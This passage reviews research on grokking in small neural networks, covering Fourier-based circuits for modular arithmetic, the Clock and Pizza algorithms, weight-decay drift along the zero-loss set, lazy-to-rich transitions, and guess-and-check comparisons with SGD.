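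Chughtai and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 units on 40 per cent of all pairs of rearrangements. The finished network used two representations. The simpler one assigns +1 or −1 to each rearrangement, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. The network learned this representation around epoch 250, but the representation can only narrow the answer down to 60 candidates. The other uses four-by-four matrices, and the network learned it around epoch 50,000. Together they explained 85 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing both from the scores raised the loss to 7.60, well above the 4.79 expected from guessing.

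The restricted and excluded losses again showed memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. The restricted loss had started to fall by the end of circuit formation, and the test loss dropped only afterwards. In a separate run, test performance improved in two sudden stages because the network learned two representations at different times.

However, the restricted loss did not always match the finished network's performance across seven groups. The next table gives averages over four runs for some of these groups.

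| Task | Network | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging five objects | fully connected | 0.00001 | 0.0000002 | 11.7 |
| Rearranging five objects | transformer | 0.0000001 | 0.000000004 | 17.8 |
| Addition modulo 113 | fully connected | 0.00002 | 0.007 | 6.0 |
| Addition modulo 113 | transformer | 0.0000003 | 0.02 | 9.4 |
| Addition modulo 118 | transformer | 0.0000002 | 0.26 | 15.9 |

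For rearrangements, keeping only the key representations improved the loss, as it had in the original addition network. For addition, it made the loss much worse, even though Nanda and colleagues designed the measure for that task. One possible reason is that the cut-off for counting a representation as key left out some that the network needed. Another is that a single poor run dominated the average of four. Even the worst value in the table is far below the guessing level, so the network's answer still comes mostly from the key terms. The excluded loss is high in every case.

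### Subtraction and multiplication

The identities used for addition also work for subtraction, with one sign reversed. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on both tasks modulo 97. They split each network's scores into three parts: the key frequencies, the other frequencies, and a residual that belongs to no single frequency. The table shows the loss when different parts are kept.

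| Parts kept | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 |
| Key frequencies only | 0.00000005 | 0.71 |
| Key and other frequencies | 0.00000005 | 0.56 |
| Key frequencies and residual | 0.0000001 | 0.000005 |
| Everything except the key frequencies | 5.4 | 21.9 |

A network that does subtraction needs the key frequencies, because deleting them ruins its performance, but they are not sufficient. Adding the other frequencies to them barely helps, while adding the residual restores nearly all of the performance. The restricted loss of such a network would stop at 0.71 even when the network subtracts perfectly, so someone who relied on this measure would conclude that the circuit was still incomplete.

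Furuta and colleagues found that the embedding for subtraction uses few frequencies, as it does for addition, but that the later layers contain more cosine than sine. They connect this to a − b being different from b − a. The excluded loss seems a safer choice here because it requires only that the general solution depend on the key frequencies, not that it consist only of them.

For multiplication, the network uses all frequencies about equally, with a bias toward cosines, so there are no key frequencies to keep. A likely explanation is that the Fourier transform takes the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so multiplying them means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁶, or 1. Because multiplying numbers amounts to adding their exponents, the waves follow the order of the exponents instead of the order of the numbers.

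One of Furuta and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. They froze all of a transformer trained on multiplication except its input and output embeddings, then retrained those on addition. The network generalised sooner than one trained from scratch, as expected if the two tasks share a method and differ mainly in how they encode numbers. However, using an embedding trained on multiplication hindered addition.

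Two proposed measures for tasks without a known algorithm need no key frequencies. Fourier Frequency Density is the share of sine and cosine components that are more than half as strong as the largest one. Fourier Coefficient Ratio divides the weaker of the sine and cosine components at each frequency by the stronger, then averages the results. In addition and subtraction, the density falls and the ratio stays high. In multiplication, the density stays at 1 and the ratio falls. Both measures fall for the formula ab + b, which combines multiplication and addition.

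These two measures are more useful for describing a solution than for detecting one early, because they change at almost the same time as test accuracy. The timing of the density's fall also depends on the threshold. With a threshold lower than one half, the density began to fall only after test accuracy had reached 100 per cent. Furuta and colleagues chose one half after comparing several values, so the close match in timing is partly a result of that choice.

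### Another algorithm for the same sum

Even for modular addition, a network can use key frequencies without following the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with attention fixed at a constant value, which prevents the attention layer from multiplying waves. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles. The network with ordinary attention added angles, a method they call the Clock, while the one with constant attention used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

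The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can work out the sum from the direction of the midpoint. Finding that line requires only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute. The score of answer c becomes

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)),

which is the Clock formula times a factor that depends on the distance between a and b. If the two numbers are almost opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to determine. Modulo 7 at frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 for 4 + 4, 0.62 for 3 + 5 and only 0.22 for 2 + 6, although all three sums leave a remainder of 1. The Clock scores 1 in every case.

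Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping one circle of the embedding at a time in the network with constant attention. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. Accuracy rose from 32.8 per cent with one circle to 91.4 per cent with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The network with ordinary attention reached 100 per cent with three circles.

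The restricted loss uses only the parts of the scores that depend on a + b, so in a Pizza network it averages out the distance factor. This leaves the Clock formula at about 64 per cent of its strength for every pair. The restricted loss would therefore make a Pizza network look better than it is, especially on the pairs where it is weakest. A low value shows that the right waves are present, but not how the network combines them.

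Zhong and colleagues used measures that do not delete anything to tell the algorithms apart. One measure, distance irrelevance, is close to 0 if the score of the right answer depends only on the distance between a and b, and close to 1 if the distance does not affect the score. It was 0.17 for their Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network.

Zhong and colleagues also found circles in the Pizza network's embedding that contributed little to its answers. The three main circles gave 99.7 per cent accuracy, while three others gave only 16.7 per cent. They conjecture that the extra circles formed early to help with opposite pairs and that weight decay later pruned the connections to them. The embedding of Nanda and colleagues' network similarly contains an unused sixth frequency. A measure based on the outputs, such as the excluded loss, leaves out these components, but one based on the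 embedding alone would count them as part of the solution.

The Clock and Pizza algorithms may have more in common than their formulas suggest. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examined a Pizza network modulo 59 and found a group of units with frequency 15. A wave of that frequency repeats about every 3.93 numbers, so a unit that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. The group locates a number within a cycle of about four, much like a remainder after division by 4, and groups with other frequencies do the same for other cycle lengths. Combining them to single out one answer is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from several of its remainders. Clock networks showed the same pattern.

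## Once the training data are memorised, do the weights wander or drift?

In the random-walk account of grokking, batch noise carries the weights across the zero-loss set. In the gradual account, a steadier force, most likely weight decay, moves them. Networks can grok without any batch noise, so grokking doesn't require a random walk. There are also proofs of how weight decay moves the weights. Noise still matters, partly because it can also cause steady drift.

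### What the random-walk account claims

On this account, if a network has barely enough weights to fit its training data, the weight settings that fit perfectly are isolated from one another, and SGD gets stuck at the first one it reaches. With many more weights, these settings form a connected surface. SGD reaches the surface at a more or less arbitrary point, usually one that overfits, and noise can then move the weights along it to a region that generalises.

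This doesn't explain why the weights stay there. A walk with no preferred direction could leave the region again, but networks that have grokked rarely lose the ability to generalise. Generalising regions may make up most of the surface, so that a walk that has had time to spread out is nearly always in one. Alternatively, noise may push the weights toward flatter parts of the surface, which may generalise better. In that case the weights drift rather than wander, and the two accounts differ much less.

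Kozyrev models the random walk with mathematics borrowed from chemistry. The distance a random walk covers grows with the square root of the number of steps, so if wandering and memorisation cover similar distances, wandering should take the square of the number of steps that memorisation takes. Kozyrev points out that this matches the original grokking result, in which the network took about 1,000 steps to memorise and 1,000,000 to generalise.

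The match is probably a coincidence. It requires a random step to be about as long as a step along the gradient, and it can't hold for all amounts of data, because more data shortens the delay but hardly changes the time to memorise.

Kozyrev explains the effect of data with Eyring's formula for the speed of chemical reactions, which relates the rate to a difference in free energy. Because the training loss is the same everywhere on the zero-loss set, the rate is proportional to the volume of the transition region divided by the volume of the region where the walk starts. Each extra training example rules out some of the perfect fits. If every 1 per cent of the data removes 30 per cent of the starting volume, training with 1 per cent less data makes the wait about 43 per cent longer, close to what Power and colleagues measured. Kozyrev reports no experiments of his own, and he has to assume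 how the volume changes with the amount of data.

### Removing the noise, and adding more

Batch noise is not necessary for grokking. The addition network of Nanda and colleagues grokked even though it used all its training pairs at every step. Musat found the same with a simpler training rule, full-batch gradient descent without momentum. Five small networks trained this way learned addition modulo 11 and generalised late. Nothing in these runs was random once the starting weights were set.

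One experimenter informally tested whether random motion of the weights alone, without weight decay, could produce grokking on modular addition. The results were mixed.

- Adding random noise after each step, or rewarding the weights for moving away from their starting point, improved test performance somewhat. The largest lasting gain in test accuracy was about 5 per cent.
- Rewarding large weights raised test accuracy by up to 40 per cent, but the gains were unstable and accuracy ended lower than it began.
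- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves the weights like a frictionless particle rolling over the loss surface, did not produce grokking at all.

The last failure is weak evidence because the method also failed with weight decay, when it should have behaved like slow gradient descent. The other attempts show that sideways movement can help a little, but none produced an improvement nearly as large and lasting as weight decay does. These results don't rule out success with another kind of noise or a much longer run.

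Ordinary batch noise also fades as a network fits its data. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) measured this for each component that a linear network learns. The random movement along a component was proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the batch size. It vanished once the network had learned the component, unless the labels were noisy. Kozyrev's model instead assumes Langevin dynamics, with noise of constant strength.

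### How weight decay moves a network that already fits

Weight decay does not depend on the training error, so it continues after the error is gone. Boursier and colleagues analysed this for gradient flow on a training loss F with weight decay λ, where the weights w obey

w′ = −∇F(w) − λw.

Their argument has three steps.

1. Over any fixed stretch of time, a small enough λ makes almost no difference. The weights follow nearly the same path as they would without weight decay, and reach the zero-loss set close to where that path would have ended.
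2. For any position w, let Φ(w) be the point where training without weight decay would end if it started from w. Moving along the gradient of F doesn't change this end point, so the loss has no effect on Φ(w). Only the term −λw can move it.
3. On the zero-loss set, Φ passes on only the part of a movement that runs along the set and cancels the rest. The end point therefore moves at a speed proportional to λ, in whichever direction along the set shrinks the weights fastest.

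Since the speed is proportional to λ, the movement becomes noticeable only after a time of order 1/λ. Musat proves a closely related result, that the loss gradient approaches a right angle to the zero-loss set as the weights get closer to the set. The loss then holds the weights near the set without pushing them along it.

An example with two weights shows how this can delay generalisation. Let a model with weights u and v have the output

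u²x₁ + v²x₂,

and suppose the correct rule is simply to return x₂. The only training example has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, so the right answer is 2. The model fits it perfectly whenever u² + 2v² = 2, which is an ellipse. At one end of the relevant arc, v is 0 and the model returns 2x₁. At the other end, u is 0 and v is 1, and the model follows the correct rule. The sum of the squared weights is 2 at the wrong end and 1 at the right end.

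If training starts at u = 2 and v = 0.2, gradient flow reaches the ellipse after about one unit of time, near the wrong end, with v² at about 0.01. Weight decay then takes over. For the weights to stay on the ellipse, the loss gradient has to cancel any movement away from it, and what remains is

rate of change of v² = 2λ × v² × (1 − v²) / (1 + v²).

The table tracks the model for λ = 0.001 on the test input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, whose correct answer is 1.

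| Time | v² | Sum of squared weights | Output on the test input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.99 | 3.97 |
| 1,250 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 3.70 |
| 2,640 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 4,540 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| 6,890 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

From time 1 onwards, the error on the training example never exceeds about 0.0005. At first v² grows exponentially, as in the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, doubling about every 350 units of time while the test output barely improves.

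The shape of the ellipse matters as much as the strength of the weight decay. If nothing held the weights on the ellipse, weight decay would shrink their squared sum from 1.99 to 1.01 in about 340 units of time, roughly a twentieth of the time shown in the table. A similar constraint must slow weight decay in the network of Nanda and colleagues, where unopposed decay would have halved the weights about every 700 steps but generalisation took around 10,000 steps.

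### How far the proof reaches

The theorem of Boursier and colleagues covers optimisation, not test loss. It guarantees only that the weights reach a point where no small movement along the set of perfect fits would shrink them at first order, and this point may not be the smallest perfect fit. In the example, a model that starts with v exactly 0 stays at the wrong end forever. The proof requires a smooth loss, which excludes ReLU networks. It also requires the weights to settle at a finite point, which excludes classification tasks that the network can solve perfectly, because there the loss keeps falling as the weights grow without limit.

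Boursier and colleagues tested the idea on matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a table. They generated a 20 by 20 table of rank 3 and trained the model on half of its entries. The training loss was close to zero by time 1, but the model's table had more than three strong components. With λ = 0.001, all but three began to fade around time 100, and by about time 10,000 the model had recovered the true table. A ReLU network with 100 hidden units, which the theorem does not cover, behaved similarly. It fitted ten points from a simple curve by time 1 but came close to the whole curve only around time 100,000.

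At each stage of training on modular addition, Musat estimated the direction along the zero-loss set that would shrink the weights fastest and compared it with the actual change in the weights over ten steps. The two directions agreed best while the networks were generalising. The networks were very small, though, and were tested on only seven pairs.

A simulation by Musat isolates the drift more cleanly. The task is addition modulo 37, and the last layer is set to fit the training data exactly at every step, so the training loss is zero from the start. Only the embedding moves, along a direction calculated from the theory. In five runs, test accuracy was no better than guessing for the first 500 steps and perfect after about 2,000, and the embedding arranged the numbers in circles. The delay before test accuracy rises therefore does not require a memorisation stage, since this simulation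 had none.

### Do real delays and paths look like a drift?

Changing the training settings should affect the delay differently depending on whether the weights wander or drift. In plain SGD, the size of each random step is proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. The table lists the predictions from the simplest version of each account.

| Change in training | Delay if the weights wander | Delay if weight decay moves them |
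|---|---|---|
| Halve the learning rate | 4 times as long | 2 times as long |
| Double the batch size | 2 times as long | unchanged |
| Use all the data at every step | never ends | unchanged |
| Double the weight decay | unchanged | half as long |

The last row is the least decisive, because weight decay could also help a random walk by keeping it out of regions with large weights.

Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, allow for both kinds of movement. They treat training with the Adam optimiser as a drift plus random noise and calculate the average time it takes to get from the outer edge of the memorising solutions to the edge of the generalising ones. For a small learning rate η, the main term is

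delay ≈ s / (ηλ) × ln(R₁/R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the typical sizes of the weights at the two edges and s depends on the task and weakly on the batch size. This is the delay of a drift, with noise adding only corrections. Larger batches make the main term somewhat smaller, whereas a random walk driven by batch noise would take longer.

Luo and colleagues measured the delay for composing permutations of five objects and for addition modulo 127, with ten runs at each setting, and found the predicted pattern. They fitted the theory's curves to the measurements, so they tested how the delay changes with the settings, not its absolute length. The theory also assumes that generalising solutions lie closer to zero, inside a shell of memorising ones. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) makes a similar assumption and describes the escape from memorisation as exponential shrinking of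 the weights.

The path of the weights also helps to tell the accounts apart. A straight path has a fractal dimension of 1. A random walk has a dimension of 2, because it needs four times as many steps to get twice as far. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) tracked the fractal dimension of the path during grokking. It was moderately above 1 while the network was fitting its data, fell to about 1 when training accuracy reached 99 per cent, and stayed there for a long time. It rose again only after the network had generalised, when the weights began to diffuse among nearby solutions. The path was therefore straightest during the plateau, which is the opposite of what the random-walk account predicts.

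A more common measurement uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction that accounts for the most variation in a path. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), one direction accounted for 68 to 83 per cent of the variation in runs that grokked on modular arithmetic. A high percentage isn't strong evidence of drift on its own. Each position in a random walk is the sum of all the steps before it, so one direction accounts for about 61 per cent (6/π²) of the variation even when the walk has very many dimensions. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), which studies a different problem, warns about this effect and compares its own paths with random walks that have the same step sizes. The grokking runs were still 5 to 20 standard deviations above a random-walk baseline, so chance doesn't explain the difference. But a path that covers the whole of training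 includes the initial descent, which is directed under both accounts.

Attempts to confirm the thermodynamic version have been inconclusive. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tested whether the time a transition takes depends exponentially on the change in free energy, as it does in chemical reactions. Across 60 very small models, the fitted line sloped upward with one method of detecting transitions and downward with a cruder one.

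### Why would smaller weights generalise?

The drift explains grokking only if the solutions with smaller weights are the ones that generalise. Varma and colleagues (2023) offer a reason why they would be in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores for the right answers with small weights. A memorising circuit stores every training example separately, so it needs larger weights as the data grow, while a circuit that carries out the general rule does not.

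Suppose memorising takes one unit of squared weight per example, and the general rule needs 500 units in total. With 400 examples, weight decay favours memorisation, and with 600 it favours the general rule. With 5,000 examples the difference is large, so the push toward the general rule should be strong. This agrees with the shorter delays that Power and colleagues found with more data.

The theory also predicts that grokking should be reversible. If a network that has generalised continues training on fewer examples than the critical number, memorisation becomes more efficient than generalisation, and test accuracy should fall. Varma and colleagues observed this and named it ungrokking. The result supports the efficiency theory, but it is less useful for distinguishing drift from wandering, because removing examples also enlarges the zero-loss set, so a random walk might leave the generalising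 region too.

The overall size of the weights only partly indicates when a network will generalise. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) studies spectral entropy, which is high when a representation spreads its strength evenly over many directions and low when a few dominate. Mixing the representations to keep this entropy from falling delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. Another test also rescaled the weights at each stage to the size they have in normal training. Grokking was then delayed by about 8,300 steps, although 28 of the 30 networks still generalised eventually.

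The paper concludes that falling entropy, not the size of the weights, is the main cause of generalisation. The experiment shows that weights of the right size are not enough, but it doesn't contradict the proofs about weight decay, which concern a particular path along the zero-loss set. Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes their size without moving them along that path, and mixing the representations disturbs the path.

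### Grokking without weight decay

The original division run grokked with weight decay switched off, so grokking doesn't require weight decay. An alternative explanation depends on the size of the starting weights. Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights minus that product's starting value. If both weights start at 100, raising each by 0.005 per cent raises the output by 1. If both start at 0.1, each has to grow about tenfold to produce the same increase. With large starting weights, a network can fit its data while its internal features hardly change. Researchers call this lazy training, and call training in which the features change substantially rich.

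Lyu and colleagues (2023) proved that grokking can be a transition between two solutions. As Boursier and colleagues summarise the result, a network with large starting weights and small weight decay first approaches the solution it would reach with fixed features, and much later approaches one that meets the conditions for the smallest weights that fit the data. The proof by Lyu and colleagues covers particular architectures and assumes extremely large starting weights. It describes where the network is early and late in training, but not the slow movement in between.

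Weight decay makes this transition earlier and sharper, but Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking as the transition from lazy to rich training dynamics*, emphasise that it can happen without weight decay. Their main example is a polynomial regression trained by plain gradient descent. Boursier and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, grokking in regression requires weight decay. The two groups may disagree because they define fitting the data differently. Plain gradient descent stops where the training loss is exactly zero, so any later improvement must occur while the loss is low but still falling. The gradient of the training loss then causes the drift.

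In theory, the training loss in classification never reaches zero, because the network can always become more confident, but rounding can make the computed loss exactly zero. Softmax, which converts scores into probabilities, divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. If there are two possible answers and the right one leads by 17 points, the sum is proportional to 1 + 0.00000004, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1. The computed loss and the right answer's contribution to the gradient are then both zero.

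Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, argue that grokking often fails without weight decay because of rounding. After memorisation, the gradient mostly scales up the network's output scores without changing its answers, until rounding stops the learning. When they replaced softmax with a function that avoids the problem, networks grokked without weight decay. On this explanation, weight decay helps partly by keeping the scores small enough that rounding doesn't erase the gradient. Luo and colleagues also found that the coarser rounding of 16-bit arithmetic sometimes made grokking unstable.

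### When noise itself produces a drift

Movement caused by noise can still have a direction. The two-weight model shows this if its training label is noisy, sometimes a little above 2 and sometimes a little below. Let s be the learning rate times the difference between the output and the noisy label. Each step of SGD multiplies u by 1 − 2s and v by 1 − 4s.

Suppose s is 0.05 on one step and −0.05 on the next. The noise averages to zero, but u ends at 0.99 times its old value and v at 0.96 times. More generally, every step with a nonzero s multiplies the ratio v/u² by

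(1 − 4s) / (1 − 2s)²,

which is always less than 1, because (1 − 2s)² equals 1 − 4s + 4s². The ratio falls whether the label is too high or too low. Since the loss keeps u² + 2v² close to 2, v shrinks and u grows. For small steps, the speed of this drift is proportional to the square of the learning rate and to the variance of the noise.

The weights end up at v = 0, the flattest point on the ellipse, where the output is least sensitive to small changes in the weights. At this point the model returns 2x₁, which is the wrong rule. In this example label noise and weight decay push the weights in opposite directions, and only weight decay leads to the correct rule. A preference for flat solutions therefore doesn't always improve generalisation.

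Li, Wang and Arora (2021) described this kind of drift mathematically for SGD that has reached the zero-loss set. With label noise, the weights move along the set in a direction that reduces the total curvature of the loss. Vivien and colleagues (2022) studied linear networks with a separate pair of weights for each input. In these networks, the drift leads to solutions that use few inputs, with guarantees about their quality.

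Nanda and colleagues obtained networks that generalised when they replaced weight decay with dropout. Like weight decay, dropout can push the weights toward smaller values on average. In a linear model with squared error, randomly switching off inputs raises the average loss by an amount that grows with the squares of the weights. This calculation doesn't apply exactly to a transformer, but it shows why success with dropout is not evidence that the weights wander randomly.

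*The Order Is The Message* (2026) reports an experiment in which two otherwise identical networks received the same data, one in a fixed order and the other in random order. The fixed-order network began to generalise in the first epoch, while the random-order network memorised its data and had not generalised after 5,000 epochs. The paper proposes that noise from random ordering acts like a random walk that keeps the network near the memorised solution, while a steady signal from the data gradually weakens the barrier around that solution until the noise can carry the network across. Noise would then cause both most of the delay and the final escape. The experiment did not observe that escape, because the random-order network never generalised. The explanation also can't apply to networks that grok with full batches, which have no ordering.

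*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes grokking mainly to noise. It studies linear networks that first learn one component of the data and later escape to a solution with two. With few training examples, the test error stays well above the training error before the escape, and then both fall abruptly. But these networks cannot memorise their data, and their training error is still above its final level during the plateau. The plateau therefore comes before fitting, so even if noise ends it, this doesn't show that noise moves a network from memorisation to generalisation, though the test error curve may resemble grokking.

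## How much of the outcome is decided by chance?

Chance can affect training in ways other than batch noise, and two claims give it a larger role. The first is that gradients hardly affect which solution a network reaches, because most weight settings that fit the training data are simple and generalise. The second is that the random starting weights determine when, or whether, a network learns. Good evidence supports a limited version of each claim, but neither implies that training is a random search.

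### Drawing weights at random until they fit

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested whether gradients matter by fitting networks without them. Their procedure, called guess and check, redraws all of a network's weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. If the resulting networks generalise as well as those trained with SGD, then good generalisation doesn't depend on the path that SGD takes.

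Chiang and colleagues tried this on small networks that sorted images into two classes, with 16 training examples and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They also tested other gradient-free methods on training sets of 100 to 1,000 images. With so little data, they found test accuracy comparable to that of SGD.

Chiang and colleagues deliberately produced networks that fit their training data perfectly but generalise badly, by training them to get 11 training examples right and five test examples wrong. They explain why such networks don't normally turn up with the volume hypothesis, which holds that solutions that generalise take up much more of the space of possible weights than bad ones do.

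Guess and check is practical only on tiny training sets. If a random network's answers were coin flips, about one network in 65,536 would fit 16 examples, and one in about 4 billion would fit 32. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) estimates the result of guess and check instead of running it. The networks that guess and check keeps are samples from a Bayesian posterior, in which the random starting weights supply the prior and the training data rule out every network that doesn't fit. For infinitely wide networks, the outputs follow a Gaussian process, a distribution that one can sample from without drawing any weights.

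In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 training images. They trained it a million times with SGD and recorded how each trained network labelled 100 test images, which can be labelled in about 10^30 ways. They also drew a million samples from the Gaussian process.

The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the samples. The two methods had 913 labellings in common, which accounted for 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the samples. For the most common labellings, the probabilities under the two methods were usually within a factor of ten of each other. Results were broadly similar with other optimisers, other architectures and a set of film reviews. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture's bias towards simple functions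 is the main reason networks generalise, and that the optimiser has only a secondary effect.

SGD and sampling do agree, but the agreement is less remarkable than the number of labellings suggests. Mingard and colleagues also found that some test images were much harder than others, and that errors on different images were nearly independent. If SGD and sampling misclassify each hard image about equally often, the probabilities of hundreds of labellings will therefore match.

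### SGD with better starting weights

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the guess-and-check comparison and found that the starting weights, which lie between −1 and 1, are unusually large for this kind of network. Large weights produce large output scores, so the loss is already very low once the network classifies every training example correctly. The gradient is then tiny, and SGD nearly stops. Guess and check doesn't have this problem, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant doesn't change how a ReLU network without biases classifies anything.

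They generated 2,000 networks for each method and each type of starting weights, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7.

| Method | Starting weights | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | between −1 and 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD | between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD | standard scaling | 96.3% |

With standard starting weights, SGD clearly outperformed guess and check. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted all the training examples, but further training improved test accuracy for almost all of them. The best networks are therefore only a small fraction of those that fit the training data perfectly, and SGD moves toward them.

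This doesn't necessarily contradict Mingard and colleagues. Networks that perfectly fit 16 examples can differ from one another much more than networks that perfectly fit 10,000. Most of Mingard and colleagues' runs also stopped as soon as the network fitted its training data, while Peleg and Hein trained for a fixed 60 passes through the training data.

The size of the network also affects the comparison. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, wider networks generalised better with SGD but not with guess and check. Extra layers made guess and check worse and either hurt SGD or made no difference. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least for very small training sets. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, in which a model represents one table of numbers as a product of several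 others, and the number of tables multiplied is its depth. It proves that guess and check generalises worse as width increases and better as depth increases. Peleg and Hein found the opposite effect of depth on images, so the effect seems to depend on the task.

The role of chance also depends on the architecture. According to *Neural Redshift* (2024), the guess-and-check results hold under a different loss function but disappear in an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. The paper therefore attributes the effect to how a network's weights determine its function, not to the loss landscape. The debate continues, and *Deep lifts* (2026) claims in its subtitle that networks can generalise "even with the dumbest optimizer".

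### Common among the fits, but hard to find

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that random fits generalise under certain conditions. They assume that some small network, the teacher, gives the right label for every input. Let p be the probability that a random draw of the larger network's weights computes exactly the same function as the teacher. If the number of training examples is at least

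[ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, a random network that fits them has a test error below ε.

The proof treats guess and check as a choice from a list of candidate networks drawn without looking at the data. Guess and check needs at most 1/p draws on average to reach a network equivalent to the teacher, so the list effectively has about 1/p candidates. The number of examples needed to rule out the bad candidates grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

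The probability p is small, but larger than the network's size might suggest. A wide network matches the teacher if a few of its units copy the teacher's units and the rest have output weights of zero, in which case the input weights of the rest can take any value. Because so many weight settings compute the same simple function, a random draw is more likely to produce a simple function than any particular complicated one. The main theorem assumes that each weight can take only a limited number of values, as in a computer. Buzaglo and colleagues prove a similar result for two-layer networks with continuous weights.

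Sparse parity satisfies these conditions, so it is a good test of what the theorem implies about training. Three ReLU units with small whole-number weights can compute the product of three bits. Suppose the larger network has 50 inputs, 100 hidden units and eight possible values for each weight. The theorem then guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence, that a random fit to about 5,400 examples will have an error below 10 per cent. A standard bound that counts all 5,201 weights would require about 108,000 examples.

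However, the same calculation allows for up to 10^229 draws before one fits. The true number may be much lower, but it must still grow exponentially with the number of input bits, as for any blind search over weights. Yet SGD learned sparse parities in the experiments of Barak and colleagues.

A solution can therefore be common among the networks that fit the data and still be extremely rare among all networks. Sampling measures how common it is among those that fit, which helps predict where training will end but not how it gets there or how long it takes. Even if SGD and guess and check always produced the same mix of solutions, SGD could still reach them by steady drift rather than by guessing.

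Grokking also limits what volume can explain. If most perfect fits memorised, volume couldn't explain why a network later generalises. If most generalised, SGD must first have reached one of the less common memorising fits, and something would still have to move the weights away from it.

### Lucky units

The starting weights can strongly affect the outcome even when training follows the gradient. In sparse parity, they determine how strong a signal each unit receives about the relevant bits. Edelman and colleagues studied this with sparse starting weights, setting a few randomly chosen weights in each unit to 1 and the rest to 0.

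In the earlier example with 51 input bits, of which 4 matter, a unit with all its weights at 1 needs about 380,000 examples for its signal to equal the sampling noise. If only 11 of the weights start at 1, the unit depends on the majority of those 11 bits instead of all 51. When those 11 include all four relevant bits, the same formula gives a gradient of 0.0137, which is 12 times as strong, and the signal equals the noise after about 2,700 examples.

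About one unit in 757 is this lucky. The next table shows how the chances improve with width.

| Number of hidden units | Expected number of lucky units | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.013 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 13 | over 99.99% |

Edelman and colleagues proved a theorem about the trade-off between width and data. When each unit starts with fewer nonzero weights, lucky units are rarer, so the network has to be wider, but each lucky unit needs fewer examples. A unit that starts with fewer nonzero weights than there are relevant bits can still be partly lucky. For example, if it has two nonzero weights and both fall on relevant bits, it has only the remaining relevant bits to learn. The proof for this case covers only one training step.

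To see whether ordinary training shows the same trade-off, they ran about 200,000 training runs on fixed sets of 100 to 1,000,000 examples. The inputs had 50 to 300 bits, of which 3 or 4 mattered, and the networks had 10 to 100,000 hidden units. They ran each setting 50 times and counted a run as a success if its test error fell to 10 per cent or less within 100,000 steps.

Wider networks succeeded more often, and in some settings increasing the width alone raised the success rate from 0 to 100 per cent. Wider networks also needed fewer examples and fewer steps. These benefits appeared with both standard and sparse starting weights, although the theorems cover only sparse ones. Starting each unit with two nonzero weights worked best in wide networks, but Edelman and colleagues say they do not fully understand why.

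As the training set grew, some networks began to succeed, then failed, then succeeded again when the set was larger still. Lucky units don't easily explain this, because more data should only make a lucky unit's signal clearer. Edelman and colleagues leave the failures unexplained, but found in preliminary tests that the training set sizes at which they occurred were sensitive to the strength of weight decay.

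A smaller experiment tested directly whether particular units were lucky. Edelman and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units on a parity of 5 bits out of 50, giving each unit two nonzero starting weights. After training, they kept only the five units with the largest weights, reset their weights to the starting values and trained them again on different random batches. This small network learned quickly, while most networks of the same size with new random weights did not.

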